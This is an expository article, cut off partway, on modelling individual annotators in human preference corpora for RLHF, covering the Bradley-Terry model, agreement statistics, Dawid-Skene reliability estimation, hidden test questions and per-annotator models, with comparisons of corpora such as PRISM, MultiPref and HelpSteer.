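# Modelling individual annotators and choosing corpora for human preference labels

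## What a preference label is and how corpora store it

A preference label is one person's recorded judgment of which of two responses to a prompt is better, or by how much. Developers of language models collect these labels because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, but most people can read two attempts and pick the better one. Developers use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each response. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Public leaderboards use the same kind of comparison to rank finished models.

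Annotators, the people who supply the labels, differ in care, taste and values, and each usually sees a small part of a preference corpus (a collection of prompts, responses and preference labels). When two annotators disagree about a pair, the labels alone don't show whether one of them made a mistake or they prefer different things. Researchers try to find out by estimating how each annotator behaves. Their success depends heavily on what the collectors recorded.

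### One label, from prompt to training pair

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people to talk with 21 language models and score the replies. One of these people asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the position might have changed since its last update. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses this pair as a running example and writes it as a triple of prompt, preferred response and rejected response. A standard reward model needs only this triple, which does not record who chose or by how wide a margin.

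The annotator in this example scored individual responses rather than choosing between two. PRISM's interface showed up to four responses to an opening prompt, and the annotator rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Any two responses with different scores yield a preference pair, so four responses can yield six pairs.

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes the more common arrangement, in which the annotator compares the responses directly and marks a point on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Some scales have a midpoint for ties, but Anthropic's early eight-point scale had none, so annotators had to favour one response. Whatever the scale, developers usually reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" labels before training. Lambert cautions that a "chosen" response was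 only preferred to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

Collectors disagree about whether ratings or comparisons hold more information. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators rate each response on a five-point helpfulness scale and then compare the two, with six grades of preference and no tie. (A seventh option let the annotator reject both responses as invalid.) Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, which the ratings alone would have missed. Kirk and colleagues chose sliders because ratings can be converted into rankings but not the reverse. They concede that sliders take more effort to use and that two people may mean different things by a score of 70.

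### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after a paper that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(x, A) is the score the reward model gives to A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Even annotators with exactly the same scoring function will therefore sometimes disagree, more often when the gap is small.

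The reward model is typically a pretrained language model whose last layer the developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. For each label in which the annotator chose A, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

If the model already scores A one point above B, the loss on this label is 0.31. Had the annotator chosen B, the loss would have been 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over the whole corpus, which is maximum-likelihood estimation. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change the loss, and a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

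The basic loss ignores how strongly the annotator preferred one response. Wang and colleagues coded this strength as m = 1, 2 or 3, and either subtracted m from the score gap inside σ or multiplied the whole loss by m. On RewardBench, a set of pairs with a designated better response, the basic and subtracted versions both reached 91.5%, and the multiplied version reached 92.7%. So the strength ratings carried some usable signal, though the gain is small and was measured on only one base model.

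A larger omission is that the formula has no symbol for the annotator. As Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all annotators share the same scoring function and the same amount of noise around it. Suppose 100 annotators label the same pair and 75 choose A. The loss for that pair is lowest when σ of the gap equals 0.75, which puts the gap at about 1.1. The reward model ends up with this gap whether all 100 annotators lean mildly towards A, or 75 would always choose A and 25 would always choose B. In the second case, the model is tuned against the wishes of a quarter of the annotators, and the fitted score doesn't show it.

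Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, still makes this assumption because it starts from the same Bradley-Terry formula. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* makes a related criticism, that a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the effects of the annotator's culture and the interface they used. The smallest change to the model is to multiply the score gap by a reliability parameter for each annotator, which relaxes the assumption of equal noise but keeps the shared scoring function.

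### A table that is mostly empty

Each of these repairs requires knowing which annotator gave which label. A corpus is in effect a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each item judged. In a preference corpus, an item is a prompt with its two responses. Each label fills one cell, and most cells stay blank because paying thousands of people to judge tens of thousands of pairs each would cost too much.

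The main quantities of a corpus are properties of this table: the number of annotators, the number of items, the labels per annotator (how full a row is), the labels per item (how full a column is), and agreement, which is defined only where a column has at least two labels. Annotators times labels per annotator equals items times labels per item, so a fixed budget seldom allows many labels both per annotator and per item. A researcher needs many labels per annotator to learn about one person, and many per item to see how people differ over the same thing.

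In PRISM, every annotator wrote their own prompts and scored only the answers to them, so each item has one label and agreement between annotators can't be computed. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by searching for prompts that different people had phrased alike. One cluster, around "Does God exist?", held prompts from seven religious and seven irreligious annotators, and differences in preference persisted in such clusters. PRISM also links each score to a pseudonymous identifier and a survey of the person's background and stated values. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised models, reuses the corpus on the grounds that few others have the required features.

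In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 annotators in the United States each rated all 150 prompts, giving a complete set of 15,000 ratings. They rated how harmful each prompt was, from 0 to 100, and saw no responses, so this is not a preference corpus in the strict sense. The team also selected prompts from the middle of the harm range, where it expected people to differ. The amount of disagreement in PluriHarms is therefore partly due to this selection and a poor guide to disagreement on ordinary prompts.

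MultiPref falls between these designs. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as having 10,461 pairs with four labels each, two from annotators with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd annotators, drawn from a pool of 227 people. Each pair's four labels therefore fill less than 2% of a column. If the organisers had assigned items at random, two given annotators would share between two and three items on average, far too few to compare them directly. A model of either annotator has to rely on the other annotators who judged the same items.

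NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference has 7,118 pairs after filtering. Its successor, also from NVIDIA, is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which drew on more than 6,400 annotators and kept 40,476 pairs, including specialist sets for science, code and 13 languages other than English. Both projects asked for three to five independent labels per pair, which is enough to measure disagreement over an item. Modelling individual annotators also requires the release to tie each label to a person, but Wang and colleagues list only preference directions and strengths and written justifications for HelpSteer2-Preference.

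In the table below, labels per annotator is an average, the total number of labels divided by the number of annotators. The HelpSteer3-Preference range includes only the pairs kept after filtering.

| Corpus | Who labelled | Annotators | Labels per item | Labels per annotator | Public annotator identifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | Recruits from Prolific, an online study platform, born in 75 countries | 1,500 | 1 | about 46 scored responses | Yes, pseudonymous, with profiles |
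| PluriHarms | US recruits from Prolific | 100 | 100 | 150 harm ratings | Anonymised annotator data promised |
| MultiPref | Half the labels from domain experts, half from crowd annotators | 227 | 4 | about 184 | Apparently |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Annotators of the vendor Scale AI | – | 3–5 | – | None described |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Annotators of the vendors Scale AI and Translated, in 77 countries or regions | over 6,400 | 3–5 | about 19–32 | None described |

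MultiPref's labels apparently carry some annotator identifier. This is an inference from *ResponseRank*, which discusses how many comparisons each annotator would keep under different ways of sampling the corpus. Counting comparisons per annotator would require such an identifier.

None of these is the corpus behind a leading commercial model. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. He names the HelpSteer releases as the largest recent sets of human preference data. Public evidence about annotators comes from the few corpora that their collectors chose to share.

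### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It includes matches that happen by luck. Two annotators who choose between the responses in each pair by coin toss will match half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write P for the observed agreement and E for the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own overall frequencies but chose without looking at the item. Then

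κ = (P − E) / (1 − E).

If two annotators each pick the left-hand response about half the time, they would by chance both pick left on about a quarter of the pairs and both pick right on another quarter, so E = 0.5. If they agree on 75 of 100 pairs, κ = (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Kappa depends on how often annotators choose each label. If both annotators picked left 80% of the time, E would rise to 0.68 and the same 75 matches would give a kappa of only 0.22. In a preference corpus that shuffles left and right and allows no ties, E stays near 0.5, so kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one. In a corpus where annotators flag rare toxic comments, kappa can be far below raw agreement.

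Kappa in its basic form compares two people who judged the same items, which is an awkward fit for a table full of holes. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of annotators and with missing cells:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

The observed disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of labels on the same item. The expected disagreement is the average between pairs drawn at random from all the labels. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means that annotators disagree more than they would by chance. In the worked case, alpha is slightly above 0.50. With a suitable distance measure, alpha also handles graded labels, so that "slightly better" against "much better" counts as a smaller disagreement than one about which option is better. Weighted kappa does the same for two annotators.

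A published agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing which labels it covers. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 on the labels as collected. They then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded pairs where those three differed by more than two grades. This raised kappa to 0.843, and dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Kappa rose because the filtering removed disagreement, not because the annotators became more reliable. The 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference also describes filtered labels, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute it partly to the filter and partly to strict recruitment and quality control. Filtering may well be sensible for training a reward model, but 0.489 is the informative figure for studying the annotators.

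### Four views of the same disagreement

Even an unfiltered agreement rate is not enough to identify the cause of disagreement. At least three explanations could account for the two annotators agreeing on 75 of 100 pairs, and researchers have built methods on each of them.

- On the first view disagreement is error: every pair has a better response, and two people who each find it about 85% of the time, slipping independently, will agree on 75.
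- On the second it is perspective: both annotators report their preferences accurately, and on 25 pairs they want different things.
- On the third, many labels record no settled preference: the two share a firm view of 50 pairs and pick more or less arbitrarily on the other 50, where luck supplies 25 more matches.
- The fourth view is a proposal about what to do: spend the money on a small core of carefully made labels, and let that core guide a machine that labels everything else.

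## Treating disagreement as error and estimating each annotator's reliability

Some pairs have an answer that anyone can check, such as the one about South Africa's president. An annotator who prefers the wrong name there has made a mistake, as has one who prefers code that doesn't run or a summary that contradicts its source. Treating disagreement as error can work even if some pairs can't be checked this way, as long as many comparisons have a better response and some annotators miss it more often than others. A model that estimates how often each annotator misses it can then recover more correct labels than a majority vote.

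Suppose three annotators judge every pair. One is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority vote is right on 79% of pairs. Someone who knew the three rates would always follow the first annotator and be right on 90%.

Collectors also have reason to suspect that some annotators aren't trying. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes contractors who lost their jobs improving OpenAI's models because they had used AI to do the work. Another contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The report relies on four anonymous contractors, including this one. The other three worked on OpenAI projects, and two of them said that people had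 been removed for using AI. Mercor, the company that hired two of the contractors, said on the record that it removes anyone it catches, but gave no numbers. Annotators who don't try probably exist, but nobody outside the companies knows how common they are.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer made errors in patient records when nobody knew the patients' true responses. Their method alternates between the labels and the people who gave them:

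1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each annotator errs.
3. Use these error rates to recompute the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now weighting each item's possible labels by their probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the 90% annotator picks A and the two 60% annotators pick B. The first annotator is nine times as likely to pick A when A is better as when B is better. Each of the others is 1.5 times as likely to pick B when B is better as when A is better. With equal prior odds, the odds for A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, or a probability of 80%, although the majority chose B.

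The full method gives each annotator a table of error rates, with one row for each true label, because people can err more in one direction than the other. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) give an example in which two of three annotators choose category 1, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.11. Category 1 is rare in the example, and both annotators who chose it often apply it to items that belong to category 2. In a preference corpus that randomizes which response appears on the left, one accuracy per annotator is usually enough.

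The method's first estimates can be far off. If the three annotators above label a very large corpus and the method starts from their majority votes, it first estimates their accuracies at 82%, 76% and 76%. The estimates for the two weak annotators are too high because their own votes helped decide the answers they are scored against. When the strong annotator disagrees with both of the others, the method gives the strong annotator's choice only a 31% chance of being right. That chance rises above 50% after the sixth estimate of the error rates, but the estimated accuracies take hundreds more rounds to approach the true values of 90%, 60% and 60%. Dawid and Skene's abstract describes the algorithm as "slow but sure", but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points out that the quality of its solution is hard to guarantee in general.

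It may seem odd that anyone can estimate accuracy without knowing a single answer. The information comes from the pattern of agreement. Write q for twice an annotator's accuracy minus one, so that q is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. If two annotators err independently, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their q values. The strong annotator agrees with each weak one on 58% of pairs, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%, so the products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Then

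q₁² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64,

which gives q₁ = 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%.

The same equations have a second solution, q₁ = −0.8, in which the three annotators are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time. The agreement rates can't rule it out, so the analyst has to assume that annotators mostly do better than chance. As Passonneau and Carpenter note, the model cannot separate truth from lies if too many annotators are adversarial. Two annotators are also too few, since they give only one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to two annotators, both language models, but anchors the estimates with 400 human labels.

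Among the contractors in Cox's report, the method would give the one who chose at random an accuracy near 50% and ignore their labels. A contractor who chose at random half the time and picked the worse response the other half would be right on about 25% of clear pairs. The method would count each of their labels as evidence for the other response, so their labels would be more useful than those of the contractor who only guesses. This works only if they keep behaving the same way, because the model treats each annotator's behaviour as constant, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. Someone who works carefully in the morning and carelessly in the afternoon gets one average accuracy for both.

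The contractors who used AI are a harder problem, because the method treats annotators' errors as independent even when the annotators copy the same source. Suppose two of three annotators paste every pair into the same chatbot and copy its choice. They always agree, so the formula estimates that both are 100% accurate, however good or bad the chatbot is. If the chatbot and the honest third annotator are each right 80% of the time, the formula estimates the honest annotator's accuracy at 68%.

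Passonneau and Carpenter estimated annotator reliability under better conditions, with up to 25 crowd annotators per item labelling which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence. Their model assigned most items a label with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. That certainty is the model's estimate, and it depends on annotators' errors being independent. The sense of a word is also closer to a matter of fact than most preferences are.

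### Reliability when some pairs are harder than others

Dawid and Skene's model has no term for item difficulty, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. This makes it poorly suited to preference labels, because choosing an obviously bad response is much stronger evidence that an annotator is unreliable than choosing the worse of two nearly equal ones.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined annotator quality with the Bradley-Terry model, which already has a measure of difficulty in the gap between two scores. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a number η, the chance that their choice agrees with the true order. Writing g for the score of A minus the score of B,

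P(annotator prefers A) = η σ(g) + (1 − η) σ(−g).

With η = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With η = 0.5 it gives either label a 50% probability for every pair, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the scores. With η = 0 it treats every label as the reverse of the true preference.

The more common choice in work on language models is a reliability parameter β that multiplies the gap:

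P(annotator prefers A) = σ(β g).

For a gap of 1, annotators with β of 2, 0.2 and −1 choose A with probability 0.88, 0.55 and 0.27. Training on this formula also gives labels different weights. When two responses have equal scores, a label from the annotator with β = 2 pushes the scores apart ten times as strongly as one from the annotator with β = 0.2.

The two formulas describe different kinds of bad annotator. Someone who picks the better response 55% of the time at a gap of 1 could be modelled with β = 0.2 or η = 0.61. At a gap of 10, they would be right 88% of the time under the β formula but still only 61% under the η formula. So β suits a person who can't tell similar responses apart but notices a large difference, and η suits a person who often doesn't read the responses.

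Chen and colleagues found that modelling annotator quality improved the rankings they inferred from real data. They also used an algorithm to choose the next pair and annotator together, and it sometimes tested an annotator with a pair whose order was already clear. The algorithm reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the total labelling cost. However, they were ranking a fixed set of objects and could compare each one many times.

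A single β per person is crude because, as the survey by Liu and colleagues points out, the same annotator may be highly reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. The survey describes models in which β varies with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, addresses the problem that annotators may lack the knowledge to judge a response. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how closely an annotator's feedback should match their true preferences. In a setting chosen to make feedback unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

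### Why reliabilities need a fixed scale and shared items

If an analyst doubles every score and halves every β, all the predicted choices stay the same. A β of 2 is therefore meaningless until a convention fixes the unit, for instance by setting the average β to 1. Reversing the sign of every score and every β also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the convention must also specify whether higher scores are better.

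In Crowd-BT, η is a probability, so its scale is fixed, but the direction of the scores is not. The predictions stay the same if every score changes sign and every η becomes 1 − η. Chen and colleagues handle this by starting all annotators at η = 1, which means trusting them at first. If many annotators might be bad, they suggest starting each one at the share of questions with known answers that the annotator gets right. They also fix the sum of the scores, since only differences between scores matter.

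A convention can fix the scale only within a set of annotators and items that overlap. If two teams label entirely separate pairs, and nothing else links their scores, each team has its own unit, so a β of 2 in one team can't be compared with a β of 2 in the other.

Reliability estimates are weak when annotators share few pairs, even within a team. In the example with three annotators, the strong one's accuracy depended on the weak ones agreeing on 52% of pairs rather than 50%, but on 100 shared pairs, chance typically moves an agreement rate by five points. In MultiPref, two annotators share two or three pairs on average, so estimates have to pool an annotator's roughly 550 comparisons with all their colleagues. This is workable, but it depends on the colleagues' reliabilities, which are also uncertain. In HelpSteer3-Preference, with about 19 to 32 labels per annotator, each annotator's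 accuracy would be very uncertain even with a complete answer key. An annotator who gets 20 of 25 pairs right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 61% to 91%. One remedy is to estimate fewer numbers per person. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes models that share error patterns across annotators because Dawid and Skene's separate table for each annotator overfits.

The scores have a similar problem when every response in one group beats every response in another each time they meet. Moving the two groups' scores further apart then always improves the fit, so no finite scores are best. Chen and colleagues keep the scores finite by adding an imaginary response that wins once and loses once against every real response.

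Preference corpora are much sparser than the data Crowd-BT was built for. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that a typical corpus compares each response only once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model avoids this requirement by predicting scores from the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others.

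This also links annotators who never saw the same pair, which is the only way to estimate reliability in a corpus like PRISM. But the estimate then measures agreement with the reward model. An annotator who is given mostly difficult mathematics, which the reward model scores inaccurately, would look unreliable even if their labels were correct.

### Hidden test questions

Collectors can measure accuracy with questions whose answers they already know, instead of inferring it from agreement. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested two kinds of these questions on 90 annotators from Prolific. Each annotator judged which of two responses was safer for nine pairs, two of which were tests, and earned a bonus of half the base payment for passing both. All annotators got the same two test pairs, on which a reward model was more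 than 99.99% certain of the answer. For half the annotators, the tests included an explicit instruction, such as to select the first response. For the other half, the tests had no such instruction and looked like the other pairs.

| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both tests | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disguised as ordinary pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
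| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised tests separated the annotators better, by 11 points against 7, but with 45 people on each side and seven pairs each, that difference could easily be luck. Two questions are also very few, since a person choosing at random passes both one time in four. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 15, that person would pass about 2% of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues themselves recommend a few tens to a hundred test questions.

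If annotators put in a fixed amount of effort, lengthening the test quickly makes the outcome almost certain, because a longer test more reliably separates careful annotators from careless ones. But annotators who want the bonus can cut their effort until they only just expect to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the variance of the outcome then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n questions, rather than exponentially, as it would with fixed effort. Adding test questions still helps, but with steeply diminishing returns.

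The tests work only if their answers are beyond dispute. The paper gives examples of unsuitable pairs from an earlier HelpSteer corpus, including two accounts of the history of the bed so similar that a careful annotator could choose either. To find suitable pairs, it uses a reward model to pick those with the most certain answers. For most of the six preference corpora the paper examined, the reward model matched the existing label on over 90% of the tenth of pairs with the most certain answers.

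Questions this easy catch careless annotators, but a chatbot would probably answer them correctly. The reviewers in Cox's report look for other signs, such as repetitive wording and very fast work. One of their instruction documents includes a warning that AI-detection tools aren't reliable.

### Correcting suspect labels during training

Many released corpora have neither test questions nor annotator identifiers, but researchers can still look for individual labels that seem wrong. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, an early public preference corpus from Anthropic, changing only the order of the data. For each pair, it subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the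 labels, even though the models had trained on them. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice.

To check whether these labels were wrong, Wang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 label the held-out pairs and sorted them into groups of 500 by average gap. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16% of pairs in the group with the lowest gaps, 54% in the group nearest zero and 96% in the group with the highest. A reward model trained only on low-gap labels did worse than chance on held-out pairs, but one trained on the same labels after they were flipped did about as well as one trained on normal data.

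They then tried several corrections on the full corpus. The simplest flips the 10% of labels with the lowest gaps. Another replaces each label with a probability α = σ(average gap) and trains on

loss = −α log σ(g) − (1 − α) log σ(−g),

where g is now the new reward model's gap between the chosen and the rejected response. A label with an average gap of 2 gets α = 0.88. One with an average gap of −2 gets 0.12, so training mostly pushes against it.

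GPT-4-turbo compared the resulting language models with one trained on the uncorrected labels, using 100 prompts for each test. The model trained on flipped labels won 66 comparisons and lost 10 on harmlessness, and won 20 and lost 20 on helpfulness. The probability version did slightly better, with 69 wins and 7 losses on harmlessness and 24 wins and 16 losses on helpfulness. The corrections therefore improved harmlessness a lot and helpfulness little or not at all. The experiments used only one model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

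GPT-4 models evaluated both the labels and the results here, so a correction that moved the corpus towards GPT-4's preferences would score well in both evaluations. However, the researchers found that human evaluations were highly consistent with GPT-4's.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that, on held-out pairs with the original human labels, the uncorrected reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than the corrected ones. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the low-gap labels are errors. They attribute the result to fitting noise, but a model can't predict independent errors on pairs it has never seen. If the difference is real, the corrections removed a regular pattern from the labels, which could be a mistake that many annotators share or a preference that many of them hold.

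### When a minority looks like bad annotators

The main objection to this approach is that it makes annotators who consistently want something different look unreliable. Suppose half the pairs in a corpus differ in accuracy and the other half in length. Everyone picks the accurate response, but on the length pairs, 80% of annotators want the shorter response and 20% want the longer one.

A model that estimates one accuracy per annotator will treat the majority's choice as the true label and estimate that each minority annotator is right half the time. That is no better than random guessing, so the model gives the minority's labels no weight, even on the accuracy pairs, where they never make a mistake.

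The problem is worse if the corpus has only length pairs. The minority annotators are then "wrong" every time, and the model counts each of their labels as a vote for the response they rejected, which is the same correction that makes a saboteur's labels useful.

A good fit to the Bradley-Terry model doesn't show whether annotators disagree because they choose partly at random or because their preferences differ. Sun and colleagues derive the model's formula from annotators who never choose at random. Each has fixed personal leanings towards particular responses, which vary from person to person according to a logistic distribution. Sun and colleagues note that the same formula can be derived by assuming that the act of comparing is random instead.

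When annotators label the same pairs, their agreement can help distinguish a shared minority preference from random labelling. Two coin-tossers agree on about half of the length pairs, while two members of the minority agree on all of them. An analyst who finds such a cluster knows that the assumption of independent errors has failed. But annotators who copied the same chatbot or misread the instructions in the same way would also form a cluster, so the labels alone can't show whether its members have a legitimate preference.

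Defenders of annotator models reply that the models need not assume a single true answer. If reliability can vary with the type of prompt, the minority annotators get full weight on accuracy pairs and less weight only on length pairs. Richer models give each group, or each person, their own scores. An error is then a departure from what that group or person usually prefers.

I think this reply works against the objection as stated, but it gives up much of what made the error view attractive.

 

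The richer models need many more labels per annotator. Someone also has to decide whose scores the language model should follow. Liu and colleagues list an average, a subgroup's scores and a personal score among the options. A sufficiently flexible model could also treat the contractor who picked the worst responses as someone who prefers bad writing.

Ruling that out requires evidence from outside the preference labels. Collectors can ask an annotator the same question twice, but a determined saboteur would also answer consistently. Test questions with checkable answers work better, because the annotators who like long responses would pass them, while the saboteur and the coin-tosser would mostly fail. The test set must exclude length pairs, but a reward model trained on the majority's labels could be very certain about those too, and so propose them as test questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues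 suggest that human experts filter the reward model's candidates, and those experts would need to check whether each answer is correct or merely popular.

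## Treating disagreement as perspective and predicting each annotator's labels

On the perspective view, annotators who prefer longer responses aren't wrong, so there is no true label to recover from the votes. The aim is instead to predict the label each person would give a new item. Researchers in natural language processing developed the methods for this on classification corpora, whose annotators judged whether a post is hateful, which emotion a comment expresses, or whether someone in a story behaved badly. Almost none of these annotators compared two responses to a prompt, so the results are limited evidence about preference labels.

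### The case for keeping every label

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) argue that majority votes can exclude the judgments of the people who know most about a subject. They cite a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Crowdsourcing platforms have few such annotators, so a majority vote would usually override their labels.

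Majority votes can also make a corpus inconsistent even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose two posts contain the same insult and go to different groups of three annotators. If two people in the first group find the insult hateful but only one in the second does, only the first group's post is labelled hateful. A model trained on the votes has to treat this difference as noise, while one trained on individual labels can learn that only some annotators find the insult hateful. Dawid and Skene's method also allows for systematic differences between annotators, but Davani and colleagues object that such methods still produce a single label and hide how much people disagreed.

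Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, extend the case to preference corpora. They distinguish annotation errors, such as misread instructions and misclicks, from "human label variation", the disagreement that remains when everyone has done the task properly. Many researchers now keep this variation because it can make models more accurate. Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve it as a *Selbstzweck* (an end in itself) because it records the range of people's values, and so should keep the individual labels even if a model trained on majority votes scores just as well.

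Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. The second figure depends on deciding which disagreements are errors, and Xu and colleagues concede that this remains a practical challenge. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, left this to the collectors, choosing eight corpora with their own quality controls and treating the labels in them as genuine.

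### One output layer for each annotator

Most of the experiments start from BERT, an older language model whose base version turns a text x into a vector h(x) of 768 numbers. An ordinary classifier adds one output layer, which converts this vector into a probability for each label. Davani and colleagues gave every annotator j their own output layer, with weights W_j and b_j:

P(label | x, j) = softmax(W_j h(x) + b_j),

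where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Each label in the corpus adjusts the layer of the annotator who gave it, and also adjusts BERT, which all the annotators share. With two possible labels, a layer has 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 parameters.

They tested this design on the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 annotators labelled 27,665 social media posts, and compared it with three other designs. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags.

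| Design | F1 on the majority label | F1 on individual labels | Training time in minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| A separate BERT for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| One shared layer with an output for each annotator | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| A separate layer for each annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

Predicting all 18 annotators' labels and then taking a vote beat training on the votes, with almost no extra computation. However, the last two designs can represent the same predictions, because a softmax over two scores depends only on the difference between the scores. The gap of about 2.5 points between those designs must therefore come from differences in training, and it is larger than the gain over the ordinary classifier. The experiment also has no score for the ordinary classifier on individual labels, so it can't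 show that the separate layers captured anything about individuals.

If a share p of the layers predicts "hateful", the variance of the predictions is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. This variance averaged 0.049 on posts where the predicted majority label was right and 0.170 where it was wrong, so a platform could send high-variance posts to a human moderator. Individual predictions also let a developer decide whose predictions should count, which is the idea behind jury learning.

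The design works poorly when annotators give few labels, because each layer learns only from its own annotator's labels. In GoEmotions, a corpus of Reddit comments, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set. Annotators marked fear in about 1.6% of comments, so someone with 100 labels would have one or two examples of it. With all 82 annotators included, the separate layers beat majority-label training on two of six emotions. After Davani and colleagues removed those 29 annotators, the layers beat it on four, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

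Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, made the missing comparison on three other corpora. In all three, separate layers scored lower on the paper's annotator-level F1 than a model given no information about the annotator. In MultiDomain Agreement, a corpus of possibly offensive tweets with 819 annotators, separate layers scored 61.9 and the other model 66.8. The corpus's annotators gave about 60 labels each on average, more than in HelpSteer3-Preference or PRISM.

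One remedy is to let similar annotators share a layer, as Davani and colleagues suggested. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree and models each group. It reports better results than both majority voting and individual models, with less computation. However, an annotator with unusual views gets the predictions of the nearest group.

### A learned vector for each annotator

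A cheaper approach keeps one output layer and adds information about the annotator to the input. Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, describe the simplest version, the user token. The model represents a text as a list of word vectors w₁, …, w_n, and the user token is one more vector u_j at the end:

[w₁, …, w_n, u_j].

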